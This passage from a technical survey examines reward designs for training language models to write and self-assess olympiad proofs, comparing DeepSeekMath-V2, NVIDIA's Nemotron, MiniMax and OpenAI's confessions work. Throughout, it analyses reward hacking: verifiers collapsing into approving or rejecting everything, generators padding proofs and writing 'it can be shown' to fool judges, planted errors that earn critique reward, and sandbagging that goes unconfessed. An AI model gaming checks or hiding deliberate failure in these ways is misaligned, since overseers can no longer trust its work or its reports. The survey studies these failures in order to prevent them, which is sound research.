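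The last stabilizer is a penalty on yes votes. It applies to responses that failed at least one item, and it lowers the verifier's yes rate on every item of those responses that received any yes votes. The full training objective is

> generator reward + λᵥ × verifier accuracy − λₚ × yes rate on failed responses

where λᵥ and λₚ are weights that the developer chooses.

The penalty has a mathematical motivation. Dash and colleagues consider the generator that best balances high scores from a given verifier against staying close to the original model. They then ask how the verifier should change to make this generator more likely to write known good responses. It should raise the scores of those responses and lower the scores of what the generator typically writes. Raising every score equally has no effect, because the effects of raising the two sets of scores cancel. The penalty roughly approximates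 lowering the scores of typical responses.

The penalty has two weaknesses because it applies only to responses that fail. If a response about Paris fails only because it contains "travel", the penalty also pushes down the correct yes votes for its three bullet points. And once the verifier approves everything, no response fails, so the penalty has nothing to act on. It can slow a drift toward leniency, but the gold examples would have to reverse a complete collapse.

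After 100 training steps, the protected models scored as follows on IFEval:

| Verifier training data | Votes per item | Penalty weight λₚ | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 73.89 |
| Gold examples | 3 | 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Gold examples | 3 | 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Gold and recent examples | 3 | not stated | 76.27 |
| Gold and recent examples | 8 | not stated | 77.02 |

The gains are real but small, and each improvement from one row to the next is only a handful of prompts. The lighter penalty did better, which fits the worry that the penalty also suppresses correct approvals. The runs with stabilizers were only a quarter as long as the run that lost 19 points, so the results don't show that the stabilizers would keep working for 400 steps.

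### Blanket confession and blanket approval

A fixed verifier and a shared one encourage opposite behaviors. Suppose a generator writes 100 proofs and 30 are good. That is roughly the share of fully correct proofs in IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use for testing.

If the verifier is accurate and fixed, blanket confession matches it 70 times and calling every proof perfect matches it only 30 times.

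If the verifier shares the generator's weights, both roles can change together. They agree 100 times out of 100 if they call everything perfect, and also if they call everything flawed. Agreement alone doesn't favor either habit, but the reward for good proofs does. Under DeepSeekMath-V2's formula, with every critique earning a full meta-score, the average rewards are:

| Verdict on the 100 proofs | Fixed, accurate verifier | Verifier that changes with the generator |
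|---|---|---|
| All flawed | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| All perfect | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Each judged correctly | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With a shared verifier, approving every proof earns more than twice as much reward as judging honestly. The model can also reach this strategy gradually, because the average reward rises by about 0.05 for each additional tenth of the bad proofs that it approves in both roles. A meta-verifier that accepts critiques naming no flaws wouldn't prevent this. DeepSeekMath-V2's alternating training does prevent it within each round, because the verifier stays fixed.

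A shared model can also collapse into rejecting nearly everything if its verdicts earn reward for matching labels. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, observed this with a 3-billion-parameter model on short-answer mathematics. They had no answer key, so they treated the model's most frequent answer to each problem as correct. In a baseline run that didn't balance answers labeled correct with those labeled wrong, the verifier came to reject nearly all solutions, including correct ones. The model then tried to revise every solution it had rejected, and its final accuracy fell from about 45 percent to nearly zero. Pan, Yan and colleagues suggest that the answers labeled correct resembled one another while those labeled wrong varied widely, so the verifier learned many signs of error but few of correctness.

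### A reward that gives constant labels nothing

The reward with which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their step-by-step verifier, published in October 2026, works against constant verdicts in both directions. In their data, the first faulty step and all the steps after it count as incorrect. On a flawed proof, the step reward is

> share of correct steps labeled correct × share of incorrect steps labeled incorrect

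Each share is a recall, the fraction of a class that the verifier identifies. The total reward weights this product by 0.7 and a correct overall verdict on the proof by 0.3. The reward is zero if the verifier's overall verdict contradicts its step labels.

Take a ten-step proof that first goes wrong at step 7, so that steps 1 to 6 are correct and steps 7 to 10 are incorrect:

| Verifier's labels | Steps labeled rightly | Recall on correct steps | Recall on incorrect steps | Step reward | Total reward |
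|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All incorrect | 4 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Error starts at step 4 | 7 of 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Error starts at step 9 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Error starts at step 7 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If the step reward were the share of steps labeled correctly, marking every step correct would earn 0.6, but with the product it earns 0. Marking every step incorrect also earns a step reward of 0, although the right overall verdict still adds 0.30. The exception is a proof whose first step is wrong. All its steps then count as incorrect, so marking them all incorrect is right. It earns the full reward because the formula sets the recall on correct steps to 1 when there are none.

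The product applies only to flawed proofs. On a sound proof, the step reward is 1 if the verifier marks every step correct and 0 otherwise. A verifier that approves everything would therefore still average a step reward equal to the share of sound proofs, which is about 0.60 in this dataset.

The published results are consistent with this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same recipe to train a verifier on PRM800K, the older set of human step labels. It accepted about 79 percent of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, although only 30 percent were correct. Given 16 proofs of one problem, it picked a correct proof 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for random choice and 35.9 percent for the verifier trained on their own data. The two verifiers differ in training data but not in reward, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the product helps.

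A generator's self-assessment gives one score to a whole proof, so a developer would have to adapt the reward before using it there. One option is to calculate the recalls over many proofs. With 30 good proofs and 70 bad ones, blanket confession identifies all the bad proofs and none of the good ones, so the product of the two recalls is 0. A generator that correctly identifies 20 of the good proofs and 56 of the bad ones gets 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.53. Under plain agreement, it would beat blanket confession by only 76 matches to 70.

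This version gives a single reward for 100 proofs, which offers little guidance on which self-assessments were right. If the developer calculates the reward separately for each problem, then on a problem where every proof fails there are no good proofs to identify, and a generator that labels all its proofs wrong again earns the full reward. Labeling individual steps would solve the guidance problem, but a generator could plant an error at step 7 and then mark it. The labels must also come from somewhere other than a drifting verifier. If the verifier approves every proof, no proof counts as bad, and a generator that also approves everything earns the full reward.

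### Keeping a changing verifier anchored

For short-answer mathematics, an answer key can supply outside labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained one model to alternate between solving problems and judging its own solutions. The answer key determined the reward in both phases, so approving a wrong solution earned nothing. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 steps:

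| Model size | Solving only | Both in the same step | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

So sharing weights doesn't inevitably cause collapse. But when the labels come from the model itself, approval can rise without accuracy, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with its reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. As the model learned from its own verdicts, the share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. When Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed.

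For proofs, outside labels must come from experts or Lean, and their cost makes a frozen copy of the verifier attractive. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen judge with one that changed with the model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a safety task using its own verdicts, deliberately flipping some so that 72 percent agreed with an outside judge. After a first update that was the same in both runs, answer quality fell another 12.8 points by the third round with the changing judge, but only 0.1 points with the frozen one. With only 17 percent agreement, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

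A frozen verifier can't become more lenient, but the generator can still learn which errors the verifier misses. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it the model's wrong answers from before and after training. The judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 percent of those from after. The model gave about as many wrong answers as before, but they were more convincing.

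Freezing the verifier also prevents it from improving. When Pan, Yan and colleagues excluded the verifier from training, final accuracy on one mathematics benchmark was 64.6 percent instead of 71.9. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) likewise found worse results with a frozen verifier on all five of its benchmarks, because the generator kept improving while the verifier did not. A compromise is to freeze the verifier while the generator trains, then update it on freshly labeled proofs. This anchors the verifier only if some of the new labels come from outside the model.

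Balancing the data addresses cases where one verdict is right much more often than the other. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a verifier trained on mostly wrong solutions tended to reject everything, and they switched to balanced samples. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a verifier that always gives the same verdict is right half the time. Chen and colleagues rebalance throughout training because a model's solutions are mostly wrong at first and may be mostly right later. They also discard problems on which every solution is wrong, much as Singh and colleagues did to prevent the empty solution loop.

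Pan, Yan and colleagues avoided the reject-everything collapse with balanced samples, but they also changed the training algorithm, so balancing may not be the only reason. In a run with a smaller model, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught rose from about 22 to nearly 50 percent, while it rejected only about 5 percent of the correct ones. Their labels came from majority votes over final answers, a method that can't be used for proofs.

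Balancing also can't correct bad labels. If a lenient verifier selects the "good" half of the training set, that half will contain flawed proofs, and training on it will make the verifier even more lenient. A developer could catch this early by having experts label a sample of the generator's latest proofs, then tracking separately how many of the good ones the verifier accepts and how many of the bad ones it rejects. If the verifier were collapsing into always saying yes, it would reject fewer of the bad proofs, even while the training reward was rising.

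## Nemotron at IMO 2026 and other ways to remove or separate the reward

Most countermeasures so far keep the self-assessment reward and try to repair it. A developer can also drop the reward, or keep it but stop it from influencing the proof. NVIDIA and MiniMax trained models on full proofs without it. The experiments that separate the self-assessment reward from the task reward used short-answer mathematics, code and instruction following.

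### NVIDIA sets the weight to zero

In September 2026, NVIDIA released the models behind its entry to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, and largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design, but raised the weight on the proof score from 0.76 to 1 and cut the weight on the self-assessment from 0.24 to 0. They give no reason for this change and report no comparison run with the original weights, so their recipe doesn't show whether the self-assessment reward helps or harms.

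According to NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-RL*, the training prompts still ask for a self-evaluation after each solution. Once a proof is finished, the reward is the same whether the self-evaluation admits a flaw, hedges or claims success, so the generator has no incentive to choose one over another. It still benefits from finding a flaw before it finishes, because the repaired proof scores higher.

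The choice of problems also makes groups in which every proof fails much rarer. Moshkov and colleagues kept 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by a DeepSeek model. If the generator solves a problem one time in four, all 16 attempts in a group fail about 1 percent of the time. If it solves a problem one time in twenty, they all fail 44 percent of the time, but the filter removes about four in five of those problems. When a whole group does fail, its rewards are identical, so the training method skips it. Under DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, the same group could teach the generator to report that its proofs are flawed.

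A developer could use this filter and keep the self-assessment reward, but the filter wouldn't remove the incentive for blanket confession. At a success rate of one in four, with full marks for every critique, blanket confession earns 0.37 under the original weights, while always claiming success earns 0.25.

NVIDIA also trained a second specialist by fine-tuning, without a reward. It learned from 414,890 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including about 127,000 proofs and revisions, 236,000 verifications and 52,000 meta-verifications. Moshkov and colleagues kept a proof only if it came with a self-evaluation. This specialist could therefore learn to judge proofs by imitation, although the listed filters don't check whether the self-evaluations are correct. NVIDIA trained each specialist separately from the general release, so the one trained by reinforcement learning did not learn from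 this data first.

During the contest, the system used separate verification instead of self-assessment. The general model and the two specialists wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. Each specialist then read every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it scored 1 in all 16 readings. Otherwise, the system used the critiques to revise the best proofs for up to eight rounds.

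Moshkov and colleagues don't report how accurate the generators' self-scores are, but they did test the models as verifiers. The test used 300 proofs, mostly difficult ones, and a proof counted as correct if a jury of outside models gave it full marks. A model accepted a proof if all of its eight readings gave a 1:

| Verifier | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
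| Reinforcement learning specialist | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned specialist | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, all 16 readings | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The reinforcement learning specialist became a stricter judge, although its training reward was based only on its own proofs. It also rejected far more correct proofs, so it is less clear whether it became a better judge.

A strict panel suits a search, where a wrong rejection only causes delay but a wrong acceptance ends the work on that problem. If the same panel decided the training reward, it would badly distort self-assessment. At these rates, a generator that got 60 percent of its proofs right would pass only about 12 percent of the time, so it could match the verdict 88 percent of the time by always confessing that its proof was wrong.

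### A blind spot shared by the verifier and the jury

The system scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The official graders gave full marks to four of its six solutions and one point out of seven to each of the other two, for Problems 3 and 6.

Nemotron's internal verifier had put the total at roughly 32. After the contest, Moshkov and colleagues had the outside jury (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) grade the leading proofs, and it also gave roughly 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that this looks like a blind spot common to model-based verification rather than noise in their own verifier.

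The error was small. The models gave the two proofs a total of about four points out of 14, and the official graders gave them two. Neither search had produced a unanimously accepted proof by the end of the contest, so the verifier had not passed either submission as complete. It could also still detect improvement. When the search continued past the deadline, the verifier scored a new solution to Problem 6 above the submitted one, and independent mathematicians, grading unofficially, gave the new solution four points out of seven.

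For a reward based on agreement, though, the direction of the error matters more than its size. A generator gets more reward for repeating the verifier's overestimate than for predicting the score an expert would give. A developer might not notice the error by checking the self-scores against a jury from three other companies, because the jury could make the same mistake. Human graders exposed the error at IMO 2026.

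Outside models do catch some errors. In tests before the contest, the two specialists unanimously accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave one of them 0. NVIDIA's three models had given that proof full marks in all 24 readings. It relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer.

Two points on two problems is weak evidence by itself. Another NVIDIA team, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), made a larger comparison in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They had a DeepSeek model grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of 30 advanced olympiad-style problems 64 times. The model's grades averaged 73.8 out of 100, while human experts had given 61.9. When the team instead set a proof's score to 0 if any of its 64 grades was 0, the overall score was 57.7, slightly below the experts' score. So at least some of the grades reflected flaws that the average hid.

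Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, suggest one reason for such generosity. Reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' results on measures of proof judging but not their precision in identifying correct final answers. The researchers take this as a sign that current models often reward style and procedure over mathematical validity.

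Setting the self-assessment weight to zero removes the generator's reward for endorsing an error that its verifier misses, but the generator still earns a proof score for writing the error.

### MiniMax's outside judges

The Chinese company MiniMax also rejected combining self-verification with meta-verification because, according to its paper *MaxProof*, its models weren't yet good enough at verification to supply a reliable reward. For its M3 model, MiniMax used outside frontier models as verifiers and rewarded only the proof.

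An earlier attempt, with the M2 model and a single judge working from a rubric, had gone wrong. MiniMax compared the training scores with those of an independent scorer and counted a false positive when a proof got at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer. Over the course of training, false positives rose from about 2.9 to 8.0 percent of proofs. The proofs also changed in form:

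- Their visible length nearly tripled, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters.
- Between 70 and 80 percent of them came to use set headings such as "Step 1" or "Verification".
- The share opening with "We are given" rose from 10 to 90 percent, while openings such as "To prove" fell from about 80 to 10 percent.
- At the hard points, the model asserted a result with phrases like "it can be shown" and left out the derivation.

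This is rare direct evidence, from full proofs, of a generator fitting its writing to one verifier. The generator got no reward for self-assessment, so the proof score alone can produce this effect. If MiniMax had also rewarded agreement with the verifier, the generator would have maximized its reward on those false positives by praising them.

When training M3, MiniMax prioritized avoiding false positives, even if that meant rejecting more good proofs. Simple rules first give 0 to malformed or excessively long answers. A model then rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format to reduce the influence of style. Three verifier setups, built from two models with or without a rubric, score the rewritten proof, and the lowest score counts. MiniMax also discards groups in which the scores barely differ, because the differences are probably noise.

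MiniMax reports that narrowing the reward in this way was one of its most effective defenses against reward hacking, but it gives no false-positive rate for M3 to compare with the 8.0 percent. Taking the lowest score would also work badly with a self-assessment reward. Suppose 60 percent of a generator's proofs are sound and each of three verifiers independently passes 90 percent of the sound ones. Only 44 percent of the proofs would pass all three verifiers, and once the success rate is below one half, always confessing failure scores higher than claiming success.

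MiniMax still wanted M3 to be able to judge proofs, and trained a separate copy of the base model for that, which it later merged into M3. This verifier reads a proof from the earlier training, lists the errors and gives one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". Its reward is

> 0.7 × match with the known errors + 0.3 × match with the known verdict

The proofs already exist when this training begins, so the model can't insert a flaw or submit a blank page to make its judging easier. Giving the same verdict every time would also earn little. MiniMax balanced the four verdicts, so always answering "has errors" without finding any would earn about 0.075 on average, if only an exact match counts. Always answering "no errors" could earn about 0.25, if an empty list counts as a match on the proofs that have none.

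However, the known errors and verdicts come from whichever outside model is harshest in each case, so the verifier can still earn reward by copying that model's mistakes.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

A developer who wants the model to judge its own work can keep both rewards and apply each to a different part of the text. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for short-answer mathematics and code. Its method resembles the segment-wise rewards described earlier, except that the model states its confidence after the answer.

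The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a dividing mark, then a confidence. Training uses correctness to adjust only the text before the mark. It adjusts the text after the mark with a confidence reward:

> confidence reward = −|confidence − target|
>
> target = λ × share of the group that is right + (1 − λ) × whether this answer is right

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The group's share is a steadier signal than a single right or wrong answer, and the answer's own result lets the model distinguish between answers to the same question. The method computes a separate advantage for each reward with the usual GRPO formula.

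Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proof that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. If the model tends to be more confident when it is right, a change that makes right answers more likely also raises its confidence, which is already too high. The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target. In practice, a rise in accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict is probably weaker than in the proof.

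They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. These are averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR's combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Their rewards, not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Their rewards, separated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Separating the rewards raised accuracy by 3.5 points over applying the same rewards together and halved the calibration error. The gain over correctness-only training is less certain, because the correctness-only model got 60.4 percent when Ma and colleagues read its confidence from its token probabilities instead of from a stated number. On code, separation and correctness-only training had about the same accuracy, 51.5 percent.

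A model can still gain reward by misstating its confidence. Tan and colleagues point out that a reward based on absolute difference isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee an honest confidence. For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and 60 percent of the group's answers are right. The target is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right loses 0.24 on average by honestly stating 0.6, but only 0.20 by stating 0.8.

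The model can also do well by judging the question and ignoring its own answer. Ma and colleagues trained one version with only the group's share as the target, which doesn't reward the model for distinguishing between answers to the same question. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this version's confidence still scored 0.874 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.861 for the full method and 0.5 for chance. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the full method scored 0.951 and this version scored 0.836. Much of what looks like self-judgment may therefore be an estimate of the question's difficulty, and a proof generator could use the same shortcut.

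### Confessions that can't hurt the answer

OpenAI separated the rewards more completely in an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model has answered, a further message requests a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheated and the answer's grader didn't detect it, the model keeps the reward for its answer and earns another by admitting that it cheated.

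OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as exploiting a grader or inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases rather than only of violations, so it depends partly on how often the model misbehaved.

A further experiment used a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not it was correct, and the judge increasingly missed sentences of the wrong length. The confessions still became more accurate over the same training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

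*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the odds. In its example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding task and a 50 percent chance of tricking its grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that knows how it cheated can show the judge evidence, and an honest confession gets more reward if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

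The argument depends on the model knowing what it did wrong, and Barak and colleagues report that most missed confessions come from genuine confusion. Flawed proofs often do too. Suppose a generator can locate a subtle flaw only 30 percent of the time, but the judge accepts a report of "no flaws" 60 percent of the time. Then reporting no flaws earns more reward. The judge has to check the whole proof to find out whether that report is honest, which was the hard task to begin with.

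Confessions would probably help more with shortcuts that the generator takes knowingly. A report that lists what the problem requires and what the proof establishes could reveal that the generator proved an easier statement, or that it wrote "it can be shown" instead of giving a derivation.

Deliberate failure is harder to expose. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compared confessions before and after a newer round of training and found improvement on most tests. The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which the model is told that a score above 50 percent will prevent its release. After training, the model more often failed to confess fully on this test, usually because it admitted giving wrong answers but not why. A proof generator could similarly point out an error in step 3 without admitting that it had put the error there on purpose. A judge who checks only the mathematics would find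 that critique honest.

When the model had behaved well, it mostly said so or didn't raise the matter, both before and after training. The results therefore don't suggest that training pushed it toward confessing whether or not it had misbehaved. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept at limited scale, and none of it involved mathematical proofs.

### What each change costs

Take a problem that a generator solves one time in ten. Suppose its critiques earn an average meta-score of 0.5 when they describe an accidental flaw and 1 when they describe a planted one. If the generator always predicts a score of 0, the reward that shapes the proof is:

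| Design | Honest attempt | Planted failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2's combined reward | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Self-assessment reward removed | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rewards separated | 0.10 | 0 |

Removing or separating the reward makes an honest attempt the better choice. Separating it gives slightly weaker protection because both rewards still train the same weights.

The two designs treat the verdict differently. With separate rewards, always confessing earns 0.45 on this problem, always claiming success earns 0.10, and perfect judgment with the same imperfect critiques earns 0.55. The incentives to always confess and to repeat the verifier's mistakes are therefore unchanged. If every proof in a group fails, training still reinforces the confessions.

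Removing the reward also ends those incentives, but then nothing in training rewards the generator for detecting its own errors. NVIDIA compensated with many verification readings. Its full contest run, including writing and revising, used 2.31 billion tokens for six problems.

A model can also learn to judge proofs through fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron-Cascade 2 on 816,000 examples of writing and verifying proofs, and devoted none of their reinforcement learning stages to proofs. The model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO 2025 problems by writing, checking and revising its own proofs. A human expert graded all but one of its solutions, and a model graded the other. But the fine-tuning examples came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek had trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's reward method. That method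 includes a reward for self-assessment, so Nemotron-Cascade 2 may owe some of its judgment to that reward.
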